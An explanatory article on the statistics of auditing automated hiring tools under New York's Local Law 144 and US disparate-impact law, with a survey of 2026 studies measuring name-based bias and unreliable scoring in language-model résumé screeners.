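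These exceptions matter because chance strongly affects the ratio. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups and everyone has a 50% chance of selection. The lower rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one in about one audit in nine. If everyone has a 20% chance, this will happen in about four audits in ten. An audit can also miss a real gap. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the true ratio is 0.70, but about one audit in five will find a ratio of at least 0.80.

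### What an audit must contain

The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and its impact ratio:

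impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor does this for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The combinations can reveal gaps that cancel out when sex and race are considered separately. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the category's size and selection rate. The employer then publishes the results on its website, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

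Employers do not have to act on the results, and the city has set no standard of statistical significance, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Auditors may not infer applicants' race, which Meta did for its ads. They may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different kinds of jobs. Gaps in opposite directions could then cancel out, as they can between university departments. The required calculations also don't cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

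The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can therefore avoid an audit.

### The city's worked example

The rule includes an example audit of a résumé-screening tool, with invented applicants. The table shows some of the audit's 23 categories. Each impact ratio is calculated relative to the most selected category of the same kind.

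| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
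| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The Hispanic row must contain a mistake. The tool selected fewer than 44% of Hispanic men and women each, so it can't have selected 50% of Hispanic applicants overall. Adding the men and women gives 172 selected out of 395, or 43.5%, and an impact ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.97. The other racial groups add up correctly. Readers can check a real audit the same way.

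Only Native American women fall below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio.

The 2% cut-off is a poor guide to reliability because sampling error depends on the number of people in a category, not their share of the total. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though that is enough people to measure quite precisely. In the rule's other example, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to include a category of only four men.

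### Audits of scores

The other example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. Among the combined categories, Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Pacific Islander men (3 of 4) have the highest scoring rate, 75%. If the fourth Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and nearly every other category's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution with ratios from such small samples.

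Even in a large sample, the scoring rate compares groups at only one threshold, the median. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview, even when the impact ratio is 1.00. An auditor could look beyond the median by also reporting the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

### Compliance with the law

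Few employers seem to publish audits. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and co-workers had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about automated tools. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since many may not use such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the law's narrow definition.

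The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

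Weak enforcement also makes the published ratios less representative. An employer with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool, or to give it less weight so that the law no longer applies. The gaps in published audits may therefore be smaller than those in hiring tools generally.

### What a gap means in law

A low impact ratio does not by itself make a hiring tool illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act without intending to discriminate. The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote this form of liability, called disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991.

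The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, describes three steps in such a case:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

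A divergence is evidence only for the first step. The second depends on how well the practice predicts or reflects performance, which demographic parity does not measure. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can defend a test with data showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that its content represents the work, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.60 may therefore be lawful.

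A balanced overall result is not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees who wanted promotion to supervisor first had to pass a written test.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of Black to White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Received a promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

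The state argued that it had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate overall. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had denied them the chance to compete. Under the more lenient 1978 guidelines, federal agencies will usually not examine the separate stages of a process that has no adverse impact as a whole. This "bottom line" policy only describes how agencies use their discretion, and it doesn't stop workers from suing.

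### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain "inherent biases".

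In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cited New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer that changes its decisions to close a measured gap can therefore also face a lawsuit.

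The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that practices such as aptitude tests are job-related, and an employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Statistics could still be one piece of evidence of intent.

The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as an attorney explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.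 No final rescission had been reported by early December.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Local Law 144, because the city's rule contains its own formulas. Ending the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers state the sex and race of their workers, could affect the rule more directly. The EEOC voted to propose this in July 2026, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The city's rule takes its categories from that report, so the city might have to write its own list.

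The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring mainly concerns age, which the city's audits don't cover. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide claim that Workday's tools have a disparate impact by age. The order did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Age claims fall under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address.

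### How precise a measured gap is

When an auditor has every decision a tool made, the gap among those applicants is exact. But an audit is supposed to show how the tool will treat later applicants, and for that purpose the past applicants are a sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying gap, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For selection rates a and b in groups of n and m people, the usual approximation is:

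gap ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m]

With 100 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is 0.071, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 percentage points. Halving its width requires four times as many people.

| People in each group | Interval for rates near 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 770 | ±5 points |
| 4,800 | ±2 points |
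| 19,200 | ±1 point |

In the city's first example, the gap between Black and White applicants is 8.1 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 14.1. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant even though the ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the auditor compares six racial groups with the highest one, and making more comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. After a standard correction for six comparisons, the result is borderline.

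The interval for Native American women's selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%, so their ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, is very weak evidence that the tool disadvantages them. The rule passes another gap for which the evidence is stronger.

### Showing that a gap is small

Failing to find a statistically significant gap does not show that the gap is small. Suppose the true selection rates are 55% and 45%, and an auditor tests 100 people from each group. A standard significance test will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. In the remaining audits, a careless reader might take the lack of a significant result as evidence of parity. Smaller samples miss the difference more often, so an employer that wanted a clean report would have a reason to provide less data.

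An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, then assumes that the true gap is at least that large and looks for evidence against this. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

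The table applies a margin of five percentage points to three comparisons from the city's examples.

| Comparison | Measured gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, selection | 1.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.2 | No significant gap, and any gap is smaller than 5 points |
| White and Black applicants, selection | 8.1 | 2.1 to 14.1 | 3.0 to 13.1 | A significant gap before correcting for several comparisons |
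| Men and women, scoring above the median | 9.6 | −5.5 to 24.7 | −3.1 to 22.3 | Not enough data for either conclusion |

An ordinary significance test detects no gap between men and women in either example. The equivalence test shows that this result is reassuring for the résumé tool, which assessed 2,571 people, but not for the culture-fit tool, which assessed 168.

Equivalence testing needs large samples. If two groups have the same selection rate, near 50%, an auditor needs about 1,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below five points. With 100 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the gap is almost ±12 points, so an auditor who measures no gap at all still can't conclude that the true gap is below ten points.

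The auditor must also choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any gap passes if the margin is wide enough. The margin can't be derived mathematically. A five-percentage-point margin may be reasonable when a tool selects half of all applicants, but when selections are rare, the auditor can set a margin for the ratio instead, such as 0.80 to 1.25.

### Why estimates are too high under parity

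A divergence can't be negative, so when its true value is zero, sampling error can only push the estimate above zero. With 100 people in each group and a 50% chance of selection for everyone, the absolute gap between the two groups' measured selection rates averages 5.6 percentage points.

The problem is worse when there are many possible decisions, because each one adds its own chance difference between groups. The bias is easiest to calculate for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about a person's group from the decision. Mutual information is the average, weighted by group size, of the KL divergence of each group's distribution from the combined distribution. For two groups of equal size, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

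Suppose an auditor has N decisions in total, with k possible outcomes. The chi-squared statistic compares the observed number of people in each combination of group and outcome with the number expected under parity:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

When the differences are small, the estimated mutual information is approximately χ² / (2N). Under exact parity between two groups, the average of χ² is about k − 1. Therefore:

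average estimated mutual information ≈ (k − 1) / (2N) nats

With ten score bands and 200 decisions, the bias is 9/400, or about 0.02 nats. For a yes/no decision with selection rates near 50%, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of that size corresponds to a gap of about 21 percentage points between the groups' rates. An auditor who ignored the bias could therefore mistake chance for a serious disparity.

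Other divergences have the same problem. The table gives their average estimates for two samples of 100 people when the underlying distributions are identical.

| Measure | Type of decision | Average estimate under exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Yes/no, with rates near 50% | 0.056 |
| Total variation distance | Ten equally common score bands | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Ten equally common score bands | 0.02 nats |
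| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Continuous score | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance | Score spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.044 |

With four times as many people, the Jensen–Shannon figure falls to a quarter and the others to half. Using fewer score bands also reduces the bias, but it can hide real differences within a band.

The city's impact ratio has a similar bias because it divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate in the sample, which is high partly by luck. Suppose seven racial groups each have 100 applicants and everyone has a 50% chance of selection. The highest measured rate will average about 57% and the lowest about 43%. The lowest impact ratio will be about 0.76 on average, below four-fifths, even though the tool treats all seven groups alike.

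An auditor can estimate how much divergence chance alone produces by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the applicants and recalculating the divergence each time. With ten score bands and 100 people in each group, about 5% of shuffled mutual-information estimates will exceed 0.042 nats, so only a higher value is good evidence of a departure from parity. Subtracting the average shuffled value removes most of the bias when the groups are close to parity, but the estimate remains imprecise.

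### Audits that report uncertainty

Researchers have proposed including uncertainty in the audit's result. For example, the size-dependent tests in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also give the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, this smallest detectable gap is about 2.8 times the square root in the confidence-interval formula. With 100 people in each group and rates near 50%, it is 20 percentage points. For the city's example of 17 Native American women compared with 412 White men, it is about 35 points. Publishing this figure would show readers that the audit could not reliably detect a moderate gap for these women.

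A Bayesian method can describe the uncertainty in a group this small more directly. An auditor who starts by treating every possible selection rate for Native American women as equally likely, then sees that the tool selected 7 of 17, would put the chance that their true rate is below four-fifths of White men's at about 57%. This probability reflects the uncertainty that a ratio of 0.79 leaves out, but with so few people it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

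The city could adopt much of this without collecting more data. Employers already have to publish the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rate for each category, so auditors could add confidence intervals with almost no extra work, and readers can calculate them when auditors don't. These intervals account only for chance. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that an audit also depends on its sample being representative of the people the system will be used to assess.

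## Language models as résumé screeners

A language model can give two groups almost equal callback rates even when many of its decisions depend on the applicant's name. Researchers can detect this by giving the model the same résumé twice under different names. In one large audit, the callback rates of GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, differed by only 0.16 percentage points between Black- and White-coded names, but its decision changed with the name for 11.7% of the résumés.

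### Fourteen models and identical résumés

Economists have long tested employers by sending out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026.

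The study used 6,006 real postings for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded names.

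| Model | Released | Gap (points) | Yes only with the White-coded name | Yes only with the Black-coded name | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
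| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-coded names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four had no significant gap.

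Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first pushed models too far in the other direction and then brought them closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the newest model badly, since GLM-5.1 has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. The study also included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can't show whether that model was typical of its time.

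The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested significantly favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, although its racial gap was not significant.

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points in a 2022 field experiment on large US employers, but this comparison exaggerates the model's bias. The model accepted 91% of profiles, so the ratio of its callback rates is about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in the 2004 experiment. The disparity looks larger in the rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black-coded profiles and 8% for White-coded ones, a ratio of 0.79.

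### Small gaps with many changed decisions

A pair is discordant if its two identical résumés receive different decisions. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name gets a yes, c for the number in which only the Black-coded name does, and n for the total number of pairs. Then:

gap = (b − c) / n

share of decisions that change = (b + c) / n

GPT-oss-120b changes 2,803 of 24,024 decisions, or 11.7%, but its gap is only (1,382 − 1,421) / 24,024, or −0.16 points, because changes in opposite directions almost cancel. GPT-5.4-mini has a gap of −0.14 points and 1,775 changed decisions. Both models are close to parity, since the 95% confidence intervals for their gaps lie within one point of zero.

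A divergence can't detect the changed decisions because it compares only the groups' totals. The total variation distance is the smallest share of pairs that could disagree under any pairing. If GPT-oss-120b's decisions were paired so that as many as possible agreed, only 39 of the 24,024 pairs would disagree, but 2,803 disagree when the decisions are paired by résumé.

The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Gemma-4-31B has a gap four times as large as GPT-oss-120b's, but the applicant's name changed only a fifth as many of its decisions. An employer who looked only at the gap would choose GPT-oss-120b, while an applicant who didn't want their name to matter would probably prefer Gemma.

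Even a significance test designed for pairs can miss this. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-oss-120b scores 0.5 and Gemma-4-31B scores 47. The test uses the discordant pairs only to judge whether the changes in the two directions balance, so an auditor has to report the number of changed decisions separately.

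The paper gives GPT-oss-120b's callback rate as 13% in the results for race and 45% in the results for gender, without explaining the difference, so the share of its callbacks that depended on the name is unclear. If the rate was 13%, about 45% of callbacks went to profiles that were rejected under another name; if it was 45%, about 13% did.

### Race, names and random variation

A changed decision doesn't prove that the model responded to race. The model may have responded to a particular name, or its answer might have changed if it were run again on the same profile.

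Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. But Vohra and Ravikiran warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues scored each application three times with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that 2.48% of the scores varied. Other models' scores may vary more or less.

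An auditor could separate these causes by resubmitting each résumé with the same name, then with another name of the same race, and then with a name of a different race. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) includes the same-race comparison for models that rank résumés. For example, it swaps one White woman's name for another's. It matches names by how common they are in a large collection of text.

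Suppose this test found that same-race swaps changed 11% of GPT-oss-120b's decisions, almost as many as swaps between races. Most of the changes would then come from randomness or a general sensitivity to names. If same-race swaps changed only 3%, the model would probably be responding to race, but in different directions for different jobs or profiles. In both cases, the gap would be −0.16 points and applicants would lose interviews for no good reason, but only the second result would point to racial discrimination.

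Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, distinguish "directional bias", which consistently favours one group, from "symmetric instability", in which names affect the output without consistently favouring any group. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the model with the same name did. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, while the sentence that judged the applicant's fit for the job varied more. Because every name swap also changed the suggested race or gender, the comparison with reruns doesn't show whether the difference came from the name itself or from the group it suggested.

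The most recent audit has a similar limitation. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant average difference in scores from four models, though individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-oss-120b gave an IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, but after the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Another model produced a 23-point difference in favour of the disadvantaged group. Roy and colleagues looked for such examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that scores can be unstable but not that caste caused the differences.

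Names can also change how a model weighs qualifications. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, compared with European men's names, European women's names changed scores by an average of only 0.002 points on a ten-point scale, and Arabic men's names by 0.001. But under an Arabic man's name, Gemini's penalty for lack of experience was 0.071 points smaller, and its penalty for lacking a track record on the freelance platform was 0.068 points larger. These effects are tiny compared with the usual penalty of 2.25 points for too little experience, and could change a decision only for someone very close to the threshold.

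### Identical résumés and real applicants

Testing a model on résumés that are identical except for the name measures how the name affects its decisions, whereas demographic parity among real applicants compares decisions across groups whose qualifications may differ.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B have a degree. The table compares two screening rules. For the paired test, an auditor submits each of the 200 résumés twice, once under a name from each group.

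| Rule | Selection rates among real applicants | Selection rates in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Select everyone with a degree | 60% in A, 40% in B | 50% with either name |
| Also select a third of group B's applicants without a degree | 60% in both | 50% with A names, 67% with B names |

The first rule passes the paired test but violates parity, and the second does the reverse. New York's audits use real applicants' selection rates, so Gao and colleagues' results don't show what impact ratio an employer would get with one of these models. The paired test isolates the effect of the name, which selection rates alone can't do. Both kinds of evidence could be relevant to the lawsuit against Workday, because a judge ruled in June 2026 that the company must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants and women as well as older workers.

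Names are also only one sign of a person's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that had no names and listed the same language skills but different community activities and interests. Nine open-weight models identified the intended ethnic background in 76% of cases overall. Their accuracy was 100% with explicit clues and ranged from 9% to 69% with subtle ones. A paired test that changes only the name can't detect a response to these clues, because they are the same in both résumés.

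The conclusion can depend on which sign of group membership a prompt uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signs of the same group membership changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that make decisions, does not treat its results for Hispanic-coded names as effects of race, because such names may also suggest that someone is an immigrant.

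### Tools that look neutral because they cannot evaluate

A model that gives nearly everyone the same score will satisfy parity without measuring anyone's qualifications. Webster (2025, revised 2026), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found examples among 13 models on the free versions of eight AI platforms, several of which offered both a fast model and a slower one.

In the bias experiment, each model rated three fictitious candidates from 1 to 100. One was highly qualified for a finance job, one was well qualified for a human resources job and one was underqualified for a senior job in fraud prevention. The names suggested Black, Hispanic or White men or women, and a control version had no name. The table shows how far each model's average ratings for the six groups were from its rating of the control version.

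| Model | Finance | Human resources | Fraud prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-fast | −0.4 to +0.6 | −0.3 to +1.6 | −5.3 to −3.2 |
| Claude-fast | +3.2 to +6.2 | +3.5 to +4.4 | −1.1 to +3.3 |
| Gemini-fast | −0.8 to +1.4 | −14.9 to −3.3 | −23.8 to −8.3 |
| Grok-fast | 0 for every group | 0 for every group | −4.8 to −0.6 |

Gemini-fast rated the underqualified candidate 20.8 points lower with a Black woman's name than with no name, and 21.4 points lower with a White man's name. A comparison of these two groups would therefore find a gap of only 0.6 points. A White woman's name lowered the rating by only 8.3 points.

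Grok-fast looks like the most neutral model in the table. In the competence experiment, however, Webster had the models rate each nameless résumé for all three jobs, and Grok-fast could not tell which one was relevant. These are two models' ratings for the human resources job:

| Résumé | ChatGPT-fast | Grok-fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

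Webster measured this ability by the share of the variation in ratings explained by whether the résumé matched the job. This share ranged from 0.00 for Grok-fast to 0.79 for ChatGPT-fast.

Another test had the models rate two résumés for the finance job, both from service workers with no relevant experience. One was well written, and the other used financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok-fast rated the well-written résumé 15 and the other 92, and LeChat-slow rated them 10 and 89.5. ChatGPT-fast and Gemini-fast rated both low.

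Webster calls this kind of parity the "Illusion of Neutrality". A model like this is equally unreliable for every group, unlike the employer who selects carelessly from only one, so comparing error rates between groups would not reveal the problem either. An auditor has to check whether qualified people score higher than unqualified ones.

Grok-fast had some ability to evaluate candidates, since it gave the well-written but irrelevant résumé only 15, but it failed to tell one office career from another and was misled by keywords. Competence does not guarantee neutrality. Keywords did not mislead Gemini-fast, yet it had the largest name effects in the table. ChatGPT-fast did well on both competence tests and had fairly small name effects, so a tool can be both competent and fairly neutral.

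The study covers only three jobs, and Webster submitted each named résumé to each model just three times. It tested consumer chatbots from 2025, which companies have since updated, rather than specialised hiring software. Webster later became a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the platforms, and disclosed this.

Newer models can have the same problem when they give only yes/no decisions. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Yet the model shortlisted every version of the résumé when it had to answer yes or no. Most of the models in Chen and Xiao's study shortlisted every candidate, so their selection rates were 100% in every group. These rates don't show how the models would treat the groups if an employer had to reject someone.

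### How the format of a test affects the result

Some tests create a disparity by forcing a model to choose between equally good candidates. Chen and Xiao asked models to compare two résumés that differed only in signs of ethnic background. When the models had to pick one, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which in a two-person contest means winning about 28 times out of 100. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

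A forced choice shows which candidate a model prefers but not by how much. A model that would score two candidates 80.0 and 79.9 could pick the first every time, even though any reasonable threshold would select both. Total variation distance exaggerates tiny score differences in the same way. When Chen and Xiao had the models score candidates individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

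Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, which is reasonable if an employer evaluates candidates one at a time. But an employer who asks a model to choose between two finalists for one job also forces a choice, and a small preference could then decide who is hired. The test should present candidates in the same format the employer uses.

The order of candidates also affects the models' choices. In Chen and Xiao's forced comparisons, the models overwhelmingly chose the candidate listed first, but all four of Roy and colleagues' models were more likely to recognise the stronger résumé when it came second. If an auditor always listed White candidates first, an effect of position could look like racial bias. Listing each pair in both orders avoids this.

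Vohra and Ravikiran compared formats more systematically, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications individually, made yes/no decisions and ranked groups of four. They always ranked four applications as tied when only the names differed. They also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked what the requests were for, the models usually identified them as a fairness test.

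To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank applications of different quality. They made names of each race appear equally often at each quality level and in each position. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant group difference after correction. In hiring, the gap in yes/no decisions between Black- and White-coded names was 0.2 points, with an average selection rate of 56%. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.5 points. In the rankings, the effect of being listed first was roughly twice the largest demographic difference, although the data can't rule out that the two are equal.

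The researchers also found that one of their tests had accidentally paired Black-coded names with weaker applications. After they reworded the instructions, those names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications, the new wording changed the racial difference by only −0.01 points.

### Judgements from photographs

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and they can satisfy parity while making unjustified judgements about everyone. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight of these models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions included enough information for an answer, such as a statement that the person was qualified. Others asked for something a face cannot show, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, so the correct answer was "Cannot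 tell".

The average parity gaps were small, at 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues measured these gaps in adverse answers, such as refusing an interview to a qualified person or calling someone a criminal. But small gaps sometimes meant large ratios:

| Model and topic | Lower adverse rate | Higher adverse rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian people, 0.1% | Black people, 0.9% | 0.8 | 9.0 |
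| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 9.0 is weak evidence because it depends on very few answers. The dataset has 171 photographs of Asian people, and six healthcare questions count towards the gap, for a total of 1,026 answers. A rate of 0.1% is therefore about one adverse answer, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio. The hiring ratio for Qwen3-VL is more reliable because it reflects about 200 adverse answers for men and 33 for women. The study gives no confidence intervals for any of these figures.

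Llama-3.2-Vision shows most clearly that a model can have a small gap between groups and still make bad judgements. When a face could not justify an answer, the model still assigned a role, status or other characteristic 99.0% of the time. The largest difference between groups was only 0.7 points because the model almost never gave the correct answer for anyone. Ovis2.5 made unsupported associations only 5.4% of the time but had a gap of 7.1 points. Ranking the two models by this gap alone would therefore favor Llama-3.2-Vision, despite its much higher error rate.

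### Different explanations for the same decision

A model can also give people the same decision but explain it differently. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision about a person, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to explain it. The two versions of each case had the same facts and decision but a different group for the person, so any measure of divergence between the groups' decisions was zero.

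Across 400 pairs, the lengths of the two explanations differed by an average of 29.9 words. The median difference was 13.5 words, so a minority of pairs with very large differences raised the average. The average difference was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics or to explain decisions equally well did not significantly reduce the differences.

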